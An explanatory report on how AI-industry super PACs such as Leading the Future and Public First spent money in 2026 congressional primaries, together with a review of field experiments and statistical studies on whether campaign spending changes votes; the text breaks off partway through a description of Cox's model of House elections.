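# How much outside spending in primaries can shape Congress on AI safety

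## How AI money enters congressional primaries and what it seeks

Members of the US Congress usually first win their party's nomination in a primary, then face other parties' nominees in the November general election. During the 2026 primaries, political groups with money from the artificial intelligence industry tried to influence who would write the first major federal law on AI. Most of that money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules, and Public First wants binding safeguards on the most powerful systems. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries.

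### Super PACs and what independence means

American law limits gifts to candidates but not independent spending on their behalf. In the 2025–2026 cycle, an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for the primary and general together, according to Inside Political Law (2025). Corporations may not give to candidates at all. But both individuals and corporations may spend any amount to openly support or oppose a candidate, for example on advertisements, as long as they don't coordinate with any campaign. Such spending is called an independent expenditure. "Outside spending" is the broader term for all money spent to influence an election by anyone other than the candidates' own campaigns.

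Two court rulings in 2010 produced this arrangement. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on corporate independent expenditures. The government may limit contributions because a contribution can buy a favor, but the Court held that independent spending does not corrupt or appear to corrupt. The Court left the ban on corporate contributions in place and upheld the disclosure rules, according to the Federal Election Commission's summary of the case (FEC 2010).

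Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the $5,000 annual limit on what each donor could give to groups like SpeechNow, which planned to collect money from individuals and spend it only on independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that does nothing else. The group still had to register and report its finances (FEC, 2010). Committees of this kind soon became known as super PACs (a PAC is a political action committee). They may raise and spend without limit, but they may not give to candidates.

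Independence means less here than it does in ordinary speech. An advertisement counts as a contribution only if it meets all three parts of a test that the FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out:

- Someone other than the campaign paid for it.
- Its content qualifies, for example because it urges a vote against a named candidate, or because it names a House candidate in the district within 90 days of the election.
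- The payer and the campaign dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. The campaign might have asked for the ad, for instance, or helped decide its timing.

Most of the conduct rules do not apply to information from a public source, so a campaign can post its preferred themes on its website for super PACs to read. A candidate may also answer a super PAC's questions about policy, as long as they do not discuss campaign plans. An AI super PAC can therefore ask every candidate in a race about AI regulation before it decides whom to help.

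These rules also went unenforced in 2026. The FEC needs four commissioners to investigate or issue fines, and it dropped below four on May 1, 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*. A Senate committee did not send two nominees to the full chamber until December 2026, after the elections, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*.

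Super PACs must name their donors, but voters may learn little from the names, or learn them too late. A committee that forms shortly before a primary may not have to file its donor list until the voting is over. Barton (2026), in *Illinois' Democratic Primaries*, described such committees in Illinois, with innocuous names and links to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Donors can also give through a type of nonprofit called a 501(c)(4). The nonprofit passes the money to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not its donors. Both parties do this routinely. Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, found that affiliated nonprofits supplied more than a quarter of the $714.6 million that the four main party super PACs raised between January 2025 and June 2026.

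### Why the money goes to primaries in safe seats

In a safe seat, one party is almost certain to win in November, so that party's primary in effect picks the member. Unite America's *The Primary Problem* counted 383 of the 435 House seats, or 88%, as safe in 2026, and estimated that about 22.5 million people, 9.4% of the electorate, chose who would fill them. According to Merica (2026), *The midterms are over. Sort of*, the group used forecasters' ratings to identify uncompetitive seats, then counted the voters in the dominant party's primary wherever more than one candidate was on the ballot. Unite America campaigns to abolish party primaries and has reason to present the figure starkly, but the underlying facts are easy to check.

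A House district has roughly 750,000 residents, but few of them vote in any one primary. The median contested House primary in 2026 drew about 72,000 votes on the Democratic side and 64,000 on the Republican, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by The Daily Beast. The median for both parties was lower in 2022, at around 52,000, and in 2018, at around 43,000.

A winner may need far fewer votes than the median suggests, because most states nominate whoever comes first, even without a majority. *Fewest votes wins* (Huang and Otis, 2026) cited Daniel Biss, who won the Democratic nomination in a safe Illinois seat with 38,804 votes, and Jim Schwartzel, who won the Republican nomination in a safe Florida seat with 26,153. Each had 29% of the vote. It projected that 21 new House members would win their seats with less than half of their party's primary vote, followed by an uncompetitive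 general election.

Primary margins can also be tiny. In a 2024 Republican primary in Virginia, John McGuire beat the incumbent congressman, Bob Good, by 374 votes out of nearly 63,000, according to VPAP's *US House*. An advertiser who moved one voter in a hundred from McGuire to Good would have changed the result.

Primary voters may also be easier to sway. In a general election most people vote by party label, which political scientists call a party cue, but in a primary every candidate has the same label. House primaries usually get little news coverage, so a voter may know nothing about the candidates except what arrives by mail or on a screen. Barton, who works for Unite America's research institute, argues that name recognition then "makes all the difference" and that money is an effective way to buy it. This plausibly explains why donors choose primaries, but it does not establish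 that their advertisements work.

Open seats, in which no incumbent is running, are even more attractive because no candidate starts with an incumbent's name recognition and donor list. There were many in 2026, when more members of Congress declined to run again than in any cycle for over 30 years. The winner of an open seat may also hold it for decades. Jerry Nadler, whose retirement opened New York's 12th district in 2026, had been in the House since 1992. A member in a safe seat has little to fear except another primary, as Nick Troiano, Unite America's director, noted in Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026).

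House primaries are cheap compared with the resources of an AI investor. Candidates in Virginia's 2024 primaries spent between $9,000 and $1.4 million. In the crowded Republican primary for a safe open seat in Missouri in 2022, the leading fundraiser had $851,000, according to The Columbian's *Who makes the November ballot in open battleground seats?*; outside groups spent $570,000 supporting one rival, Mark Alford, and $693,000 opposing him. The 2024 Democratic primary in New York's 16th district was far more expensive, at $25.4 million, a record at the time according to AdImpact's *In Review '24*. Thomas Massie's Republican primary in Kentucky broke that record in 2026.

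Few others compete with this money. The parties' super PACs could match it, but Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) noted that they rarely spend much in primaries because they save their funds for battleground districts in November. Outside groups can therefore dominate a race. They spent more than all the candidates combined in four of five contested primaries for open House seats in Illinois in March 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported. They also paid for 89% of the advertising in that year's Texas congressional runoffs, up from 29% in 2020, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

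### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million supporting friendly politicians of both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its main backers are Greg Brockman, the president of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had each given $12.5 million by January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Other donors include the investor Ron Conway, the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

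The network works through one super PAC for each party, with Think Big supporting Democrats and American Mission supporting Republicans. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the parent committee gave each of them $5 million in the first quarter of 2026. A Democratic voter in Chicago would thus see an ad from Think Big, and could not tell from that name that the group was connected to AI or that the same donors were helping Republicans elsewhere.

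Leading the Future's stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or that help China overtake the United States in AI. In practice it wants a single national framework with light rules. This usually involves preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws. One of its early advertisements attacked the prospect of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules."

Public First started some months later to counter it. Its central organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) whose leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Three super PACs have ties to Public First Action: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC, which supports both and passes money to the other two. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the organization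 said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. As a nonprofit, it does not have to disclose its donors.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, is the one large donor on the public record. It announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network, and Anthropic employees have given to Defending Our Values. Carson says that OpenAI and Google staff have also contributed to Public First Action.

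Anthropic (2026) stated in July that both of its gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate" at any level of government. Reports that Anthropic is paying for campaign advertisements therefore misdescribe these gifts. But the condition matters less to the network's total strength than it might seem, because $40 million for education leaves an organization freer to spend its other donations on elections.

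The network seeks policies close to those Anthropic sought when it made its first gift. In February, Anthropic (2026) listed the shared priorities: transparency from the developers of powerful models, no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July the company wanted more, including compulsory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a government power to block the release of a dangerous model.

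AI fortunes fund much of the spending on both sides. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the researcher Molly White says the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. The two sides' policies are also closer than their advertisements suggest. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Carson accepts preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law, and Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denies opposing state laws in principle. Vlasto pointed to New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Leading the Future supports the version that became law, after the governor weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. But it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for the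 stronger version and was running for Nadler's seat.

Smaller players are active alongside the two networks. Meta funds super PACs that focus on AI policy in Texas and California. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen set up You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda.

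### What counts as AI safety policy

"AI safety" here means law on the risks of the most advanced models. It covers developers' duties to test models before release and secure them against theft, as well as the reporting of serious incidents, outside evaluation, and legal responsibility for harm a model causes. It also covers federal preemption, because Congress could override state laws such as the RAISE Act without replacing them.

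Other AI issues are often more prominent with voters than safety. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area. Jobs, deepfakes and protecting children online also come up constantly. A legislator may favor strict rules on all of these and have no view on whether developers should test models for the ability to help build biological weapons. The two networks broadly agree on protecting children. So a candidate who wins after talking about AI will not necessarily vote for AI safety measures, and one who wins with a network's help may never have mentioned the subject. *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (Moore, 2026) observed that these groups keep their policy agendas largely out of public view in the primaries they enter.

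### From money to law

Primary spending can change the law on AI risk by changing who sits in Congress only if three things happen. The money must produce a different nominee from the one voters would otherwise have chosen. That nominee, once in Congress, must vote differently on AI safety from the person who would otherwise have held the seat. And those different votes must be enough to change which bills pass, given that most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. For example, if a network swung ten nominations between candidates who would have voted alike, federal law would not change.

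The replacement effect is the change that comes from having a different person in the seat. The number of races that money decides limits this effect. White doubted that it would matter much even in the year's most expensive AI race, since one junior member has little influence over a national law.

Spending can also influence people it was never used against. A sitting member who has watched a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising may decline to sponsor a bill on model testing, and a future candidate may soften a position before announcing. This change in conduct, caused by fear of becoming a target, is the deterrent effect. White thought it was a main purpose of the spending and expected the winning side to use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates." The deterrent effect could in principle reach all 535 members of Congress without anyone losing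 a seat. It is also much harder to measure, because a bill that members are afraid to sponsor never gets a recorded vote.

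## Field experiments on persuading voters in primaries and general elections

Donors favor candidates with good prospects, so the fact that the best-funded candidates often win doesn't show that the money caused their wins. A super PAC that backs ten likely winners will have a good record even if its ads have no effect. A field experiment avoids this selection problem because a real campaign contacts a random subset of its target voters and leaves the rest alone. Researchers then compare how the two groups vote or plan to vote. The difference is the persuasion effect, meaning the change in a candidate's vote share, in percentage points, that the advertising or contact caused.

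### Close to a general election, almost nothing works

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, brought together 49 such studies. Forty were earlier studies, including a few by Kalla or Broockman. The two found these by searching for every public study that credibly measured the causal effect of mail, phone calls, canvassing, television, online ads or leaflets, and by asking colleagues what they had missed.

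Kalla and Broockman ran the other nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a labor-backed group that sends canvassers door to door. The group first recruited voters into what looked like an ordinary opinion survey. Canvassers then gave some voters who answered the door a pitch for a candidate and others a placebo message, and later surveys measured both groups' views of the race. Seven of the nine studies used random assignment. The other two tracked opinion over time among voters the canvassers did and did not reach, which is weaker evidence.

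Kalla and Broockman combined the results with a random-effects model, which gives more weight to precise studies. The model also assumes that the true effect varies between campaigns, which keeps the large studies from dominating the small ones. Where they could, they estimated the effect on people the campaign reached. If a canvass finds one voter in three at home, its effect on the whole electorate is only a third of its effect on the people it reached.

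For contact within two months of a general election, the 40 earlier studies found an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is therefore that a campaign persuades about one in every 800 people it contacts, or 125 of every 100,000. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic estimate is one in 175. When they added their own canvassing studies, the average effect of face-to-face and phone contact was 0.58 points, and the interval again included zero.

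They did find a few exceptions. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then mailed only those who shared its view, many of whom did not realize that the Republican incumbent often voted against abortion rights. Support for his opponent rose by about 4 points. This required a senator out of step with the state, an issue people cared about, and an expensive survey to find the right recipients, and few campaigns have all three.

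### The party cue

In Kalla and Broockman's explanation, an ad can tell voters something new or remind them of something they already know. By the last weeks of a general election, news coverage has usually done both, and the party label outweighs most of what ads can still add. A Democrat who learns something unflattering about the Democratic nominee would have to vote for another party to act on it, while in a primary the same voter can choose another Democrat.

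Their paper turns this into predictions for each type of election. Close to a general election, contact should not persuade voters. Contact months earlier should persuade them, but the effect should fade before they vote. In primaries and ballot measures, where no party label separates the options, contact should persuade voters both close to the vote and earlier, though the effect of earlier contact may fade.

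Ballot measures fit the theory well. Across 23 estimates from five studies, the average effect was 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. Most of these measures were competitive, so competition alone does not prevent campaigns from persuading voters.

A 2016 experiment in North Carolina allows a cleaner comparison. Canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about the governor's race and a state supreme court race in which the ballot didn't list the candidates' parties. The conversations had no detectable effect on either federal race. The leaflet moved support in the court race by roughly 9 points, but the true effect is probably smaller because some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

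Perhaps the most persuasive comparison is between Working America's canvassing in a primary and in a general election. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, an open and competitive race, a visit from the group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week later. In the last two months of the 2016 general election, its randomized canvassing had an average effect of about zero. The staff and the style of pitch were much the same, so incompetent canvassers cannot be the reason for the failures in 2016. The primary result, however, comes from only one city and one candidate.

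### What the primary experiments found

The pooled estimate for primaries was 4.5 percentage points, more than 30 times the general-election figure, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to 10.4. Kalla and Broockman describe "clear significant effects" in primaries, but the pooled estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard because the interval includes zero.

It is based on seven estimates from five studies. The table below lists them from most to least precise, using figures from Kalla and Broockman's online appendix. A larger standard error means a less precise estimate, and the true effect will usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate.

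| Primary | Type of contact | Effect (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House, incumbent running | Mail | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| State supreme court, incumbent running | Automated calls | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pennsylvania governor, 2002, open | Mail and phone | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| US House, 1974, open | Mail | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| County commission, open | Volunteer phone calls | 18.6 | 8.0 |
| County commission, open | Volunteer canvassing | 18.3 | 13.0 |
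| County commission, open | Canvassing by the candidate | 42.3 | 19.0 |

The smaller effects are estimated more precisely than the larger ones. Weighting the seven estimates purely by precision gives an average of about 1.2 points, with an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8. The figure of 4.5 depends heavily on one county commission race, which supplied three of the seven estimates. The largest of those three came from the candidate knocking on doors in person, which an independent super PAC cannot arrange.

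Publication bias could produce this pattern, because small experiments may be more likely to be written up when their results are striking. Through inquiries, Kalla and Broockman learned of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and had not been written up, though they mention these when discussing general elections. The pattern could also arise because the least precise estimates mostly come from live conversations, which may work better than mail. Seven estimates are too few to tell these explanations apart. The appendix also lists two primary experiments with yard and road signs that are missing from the pooled figure. Both gave estimates of −1.4 points, well within the range of chance.

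The first result in the table is the most useful for a House primary. Researchers assigned mail by ward in a real congressional primary and measured the outcome from actual returns rather than a poll. A gain of 1.4 points would be about 1,000 votes in the median contested Democratic primary of 2026. That is more than enough to reverse John McGuire's 374-vote win over Bob Good, but far too little to close a ten-point gap.

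Even this is only loosely comparable, because the incumbent in that race expected an easy win and got one. The 1974 House race was also a landslide. None of the five studies covered a closely fought House primary or tested television or digital advertising.

### Television in Texas

The best-known experiment on political television took place in Texas in January 2006. Governor Rick Perry, who was running for re-election, let four political scientists randomly choose where and when his first ads would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports that the experiment covered about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Pollsters telephoned about 1,000 registered voters every day.

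The researchers randomly assigned television advertising in 18 of Texas's 20 media markets, the areas that share the same local stations. They grouped similar markets, then randomly chose the week each market's ads would start and how many would air. Some markets therefore had heavy advertising while comparable ones had none. The main ad was entirely positive and showed landscapes, ordinary Texans and a proud governor. Pollsters asked people whom they would vote for without mentioning the ads.

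Television ads raised Perry's standing by an average of 4.73 points in the weeks they aired, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from a research center that specializes in randomized trials. At the highest volume, the gain was about 6 points. The following week, the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. Radio ads had no significant effect, though their volume varied less and the experiment was less able to detect one.

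Kalla and Broockman classed this as a general-election study because Perry's campaign had in mind an opponent he would face in November. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) refers to it as an experiment on a primary, and the ads did run shortly before the Republican primary in March. But the pollsters called registered voters of every kind, most of whom would not vote in a Republican primary. Perry also faced little competition in the primary, winning 84% of the 655,919 votes, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas gubernatorial election, 2006*.

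The Texas result shows how television ads can affect voters who have heard little from anyone else, as in many House primaries, but not how Republican voters choose between Republican candidates. Perry was also a sitting governor whom most Texans already knew. An unknown candidate might gain more from the same ads because viewers would have more to learn.

Gerber and colleagues, whose study produced the 5-point estimate, wrote that other researchers "must" repeat the study in other settings, as quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *How large and long-lasting are the persuasive effects of televised campaign ads?*. The closest thing to a repeat is a large field experiment that Shaw, Blunt and Seaborn describe in *Testing Overall and Synergistic Campaign Effects in a Partisan Statewide Election*. It tested seven kinds of advertising about eight months before the 2014 election for governor of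 Texas. In Kalla and Broockman's figures from the experiment, broadcast television had an effect of −0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.0. None of the other six kinds, including cable, mail and Facebook ads, had an effect clearly different from zero. Perry's ad may have been better or aired more often, but the conflicting results are a reason for caution about assuming a 5-point effect.

### How quickly persuasion fades

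Perry's gain disappeared quickly, and early effects faded in other campaigns too. Kalla and Broockman identified four general-election experiments that measured preferences among the same voters, or in the same markets, soon after contact and again later. In one study, mail for state legislative candidates initially raised their support by 3 points. Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race had an initial effect of about 6 points. Both effects had vanished closer to election day. In a special election for the Washington state legislature, an effect of nearly 6 points shrank to about 2, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Repeating the contact late in the campaign did not help in any of the three cases they could check.

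Hill and colleagues estimated the speed of the decline. They matched daily records of television advertising to surveys of about 12,000 people during the 2000 presidential campaign and about 3,000 people before the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House. They compared the effect of ads that had just aired with that of ads from days or weeks before. Advertising rises and falls from day to day, which helps to separate the effects of new and old ads, but the study was not a randomized experiment.

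In the presidential race, half of an ad's effect was gone in about four days, though a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races, the initial effect was larger, but its half-life was only one to two days and nothing detectable lasted long. The county results from 2000 also showed that these brief shifts influenced actual votes, so an ad can affect how people vote without permanently changing their minds if they see it shortly before voting.

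According to Hill and colleagues, this is because most people don't weigh a political ad carefully and remember their conclusion. When they vote or are asked for their opinion, they use whatever comes to mind. A more attentive minority does keep a running judgment, and the effect lasts among them.

All of this evidence on fading comes from general elections, and effects may fade differently in primaries. Part of the fading may happen because voters return to their party as November approaches, which wouldn't happen in a primary with no rival party. But forgetting an ad has little to do with parties, and people who follow politics casually may forget an obscure House candidate especially quickly. The only direct evidence from a primary among these studies is from Philadelphia, where the 11-point effect was still about 9 points in the last week of the campaign. The second estimate is so imprecise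 that the true effect could have fallen to zero or grown. The study also tested doorstep conversations, which people may remember better than a 30-second ad.

### The price of a persuaded vote

J-PAL calculated what Perry's television ads cost per vote. The heaviest schedule cost about $3 million a week. A shift of 5 percentage points among 14 million Texans is 700,000 people, which works out to less than $5 each. This very low figure is misleading for two reasons.

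First, most of those people were not about to vote. If the same 5-point shift had applied to the 655,919 people who voted in the March primary, it would have produced about 33,000 votes at $91 each. This is only an illustration, because the polls did not measure support in that primary. But it shows how much the cost per vote depends on turnout, since a broadcast television ad costs the same however many of its viewers vote.

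Second, the shift must survive until people vote. In general:

cost per vote = spending ÷ (votes cast × initial effect × share of the effect that survives)

If the half-life is constant, the share of an effect that survives is ½^(days elapsed ÷ half-life). After a week, about 30% of an effect with a four-day half-life remains, and about 9% of one with a two-day half-life. Stopping a week before the vote would multiply the price per vote by more than 3 in the first case and by 11 in the second. Sustaining the effect until the vote is also expensive. If Perry had run the heaviest schedule for the three weeks before the primary and only the last week's effect had survived, the price would have tripled to about $274 a vote.

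The same arithmetic works for a House race. Suppose a super PAC spends $1 million in the last few days before a Democratic primary with 72,000 voters, the 2026 median. If it moves the vote by 5 points, it gains 3,600 votes at about $280 each. If it moves the vote by 1.2 points, the precision-weighted average from the primary experiments, it gains 864 votes at about $1,160 each. No experiment has established how far $1 million moves the vote in such a race, so these figures convert assumed effects into costs per vote and are not forecasts. In a big city, broadcast television may gain fewer votes than mail for the same money, because most of its audience lives in other districts.

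Where early voting lets people vote by mail or in person over several weeks, a group can't save all its spending for the last weekend. But early money isn't necessarily wasted, because a vote cast during a burst of advertising still counts after the voter has forgotten the ad.

A network that planned to spend $100 million can afford even $1,160 a vote. The more serious constraint is the number of voters it can persuade, however much it spends. If every persuaded voter comes from the main rival, a gain of 1.2 points in vote share closes a gap of 2.4 points, and a gain of 5 closes a gap of 10. In a crowded primary the votes come from several candidates, so the same gain closes a smaller gap. Effects of this size can decide close primaries but usually won't change who wins the others.

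### From one contact to a whole campaign

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one more contact, such as a visit or a few pieces of mail, but a super PAC in a House primary may pay for most of the advertising that voters see. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small for any single experiment to detect could add up to a large one. However, the tenth mailer may do much less than the first. If so, multiplying the effect of one contact by the number of contacts would exaggerate the total.

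An outside group can also change the result by getting more of a candidate's supporters to vote. Working America's canvassing raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016, even though it failed to persuade voters there. VoteAmerica's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* reanalyzed 240 turnout experiments and found effects 33% to 76% smaller in high-profile elections than in low-profile ones. Mobilization should therefore work well in an ordinary House primary, but millions of dollars in outside spending may raise the primary's profile and shrink the effect. Supporters are also harder to identify in a primary. In November a campaign can start with its registered party members, whereas in a primary everyone on the list belongs to the same party and many haven't chosen a candidate.

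In a randomized experiment, the opponent does not know which voters received the mail and so cannot target a reply at them. This helps measure the mail's effect, but donors also need to consider that rivals can see a super PAC's ads and respond to them. Rivals might raise more money by complaining about the attack, or attract a super PAC of their own. Voters might also object to AI companies' involvement once they learn who paid. If both sides advertise equally well, each may move thousands of voters without changing the result, and neither could then safely stop.

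Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party committee could measure the total effect by randomly choosing which districts to contest, or which strategy to use in each, and comparing the results. An AI network active in dozens of primaries could do the same if it were willing to leave some of its preferred candidates without help. Studies of real spending and election returns do capture rivals' responses, but without random assignment, researchers have to deal with the selection problem directly.

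## Statistical studies of spending and votes

The candidate who spends more wins over 90% of House elections, according to a Center for Responsive Politics figure cited in LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*. But donors prefer likely winners, so many of these candidates would have won with less money. Incumbents are the clearest case. *Money's Not Enough* (2022), from the Institute for Free Speech, reported that in the 2020 cycle the average House incumbent raised over $2.7 million, the average challenger raised a little over $400,000, and incumbents won 96% of their races. The institute, which opposes limits on campaign spending, argues that incumbents' name recognition and networks of supporters attract both money and votes.

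### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a super PAC polls 20 open primaries and backs only candidates who already have a 90% chance of winning. Even if its ads do nothing, it should win about 18 races, or 90%. Now suppose a competitor backs 20 candidates with even odds, and its ads raise each one's chance from 50% to 60%. It should win about 12 races, or 60%, instead of the 10 its candidates would have won without help. The competitor has the lower win rate, even though only its ads changed any nominations.

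The quantity that matters is:

nominations changed = sum over all races of (chance of winning with the money − chance of winning without it)

A win rate reflects only the first term. Nobody can observe the second, so researchers have to estimate it.

Selection can also make spending look ineffective. A safe incumbent might spend $500,000 and win with 75% of the vote, while a threatened one spends $3 million and wins with 52%. A naive comparison would suggest that the extra $2.5 million reduced the second incumbent's vote share by 23 points. Political scientists argued for years over whether this explained why incumbents' spending seemed to achieve so little. Green and Krasno thought it did, and tried to correct for it by using an incumbent's spending in the previous election to predict spending in the current one. In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (1990), Jacobson disputed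 their method and offered new evidence for the older view that challengers' spending matters much more than incumbents'.

Newer data has the same ambiguity. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *U.S. Political System Is Bought, Not Broken* found a straight-line relationship between a party's share of the money and its margin of victory in the 2024 congressional races. Donors who follow the polls would produce that line even if money had no effect.

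Expensive defeats also prove little about whether spending wins votes. In Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, Haley Stevens and allied groups spent $52 million on television and radio, while Abdul El-Sayed's side spent $5.2 million. El-Sayed won by one point, but Stevens might have lost by far more without the money. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) listed similar upsets in Minnesota and Illinois, and noted that the losers also had the bigger advertising budgets in the three most competitive Republican Senate primaries.

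### Rematches, media markets and overturned laws

One way around the problem is to study rematches. When the same two candidates meet again, most of what makes one of them stronger, such as charisma or ties to the district, stays the same. If those qualities are fixed, they drop out of the comparison:

change in vote share = effect per dollar × change in spending

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, compared rematches between the same candidates in US House elections. The estimated effect of challengers' spending was about a tenth of what earlier studies had found, and spending had an "extremely small impact" regardless of which candidate spent the money. The method does not control for changes between the two elections. For example, a challenger may raise more the second time because the incumbent has become unpopular. That would make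 money look more effective than it is, so it cannot explain the low estimate. Rematches are also unusual because voters already know both candidates, and money may do more for a newcomer in an open primary.

To study advertising, researchers can instead compare similar counties in different media markets. Indiana and Cambria counties in Pennsylvania are neighbors, both largely rural, and both gave Mitt Romney about 58% of their vote in 2012. But Indiana County is in the Pittsburgh media market and Cambria County is in the Johnstown-Altoona market, so their residents can see very different numbers of political ads. A campaign that buys time in Pittsburgh is trying to reach the city's voters and probably hasn't considered Indiana County, so the difference in ads between the two counties is close to accidental.

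Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, compared pairs of counties like these across more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. They counted how many more ads one party aired than the other in the last two months, then measured how the vote differed across the border. They also ran a less strict analysis of all counties. Their estimates for an advantage of 1,000 ads, scaled up from the 100 ads they report, are:

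| Office | Gain in vote share, border counties (points) | Gain in vote share, all counties (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| US Senate | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Governor | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| US House | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| State attorney general | 1.92 | 2.60 |
| State treasurer | 3.52 | 3.37 |

The same number of ads moved about 19 times as many voters in a race for state treasurer as in one for president. Sides and colleagues attribute the difference to how much voters already know about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of respondents could not place the presidential candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 47% for House candidates. Ads also reduced the number of "don't know" answers much more in House races than in presidential races. The researchers found little sign that ads worked by changing which party's supporters turned out.

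Their presidential results also show how much selection can distort a simple comparison. When they controlled only for election year, 1,000 extra ads appeared to add 1.58 points. In the strictest border comparison, the estimate fell to 0.18 points, about a ninth as much.

Sides and colleagues excluded primary ads, so applying their results to primaries is extrapolation. But primary voters have less information and no party label to tell the candidates apart, so the treasurer figure may be a better guide than the House one. To gain one point, a group would need about 1,200 more ads than its opponents at the House rate, but fewer than 300 at the treasurer rate. For comparison, the average county saw about 450 Democratic and 375 Republican ads in the last two months of a House general election.

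Court rulings provide a third kind of evidence. Before 2010, some states banned corporations and unions from making independent expenditures in state elections. *Citizens United* struck down all these bans at once, so researchers can compare how election results changed in those states with how they changed in states that never had a ban. National swings should affect both groups and cancel out.

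Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that Citizens United raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house races by about 4 percentage points. They compared 22 states where the ruling ended a ban with 28 that had none, according to CBS News' *Citizens United ruling has boosted Republicans in state races*. The gain was at least 10 points in Michigan, Minnesota, Montana and Ohio, and 15 in North Carolina and Tennessee. A second team, which counted 23 states as having had bans, found that Republicans' share of seats rose by 5 percentage points and their share of the vote by 3 to 4, as The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017) reported. Harvey (2020) found that Republican vote shares also rose in 26 states where a 1976 ruling ended limits on campaign spending, which suggests that the earlier ruling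 had a similar effect.

These are large effects, but 2010 was also a Republican wave year. If the wave was stronger in states that had banned corporate spending, the comparison would overstate the ruling's effect. State house candidates also raise much less than congressional candidates, so the same amount of outside money makes up more of what voters see. In that respect, state house races are more like a cheap House primary than an expensive House general election.

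### Cox's model of House elections

None of these studies covers congressional primaries. Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, does, using House elections from 2002 to 2018. The paper treats each election as a game in four stages:

1. The incumbent decides whether to run again and chooses a moderate or extreme position.
2. Potential challengers decide whether to run and choose their own positions.
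3. Outside groups decide whether to enter the primary, everyone decides how much to spend, and primary voters choose the nominees.
4. Groups make the same decisions for the general election, and voters choose the winner.

Every player in the model looks ahead. For example, a super PAC deciding whether to help a primary candidate considers whom that candidate might face in November, so Cox solves the game backward from the general election.

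Voters respond to spending according to this equation, slightly simplified:

ln(candidate's share ÷ share who abstain) = sum over groups of (β × √spending) + known factors + unobserved appeal

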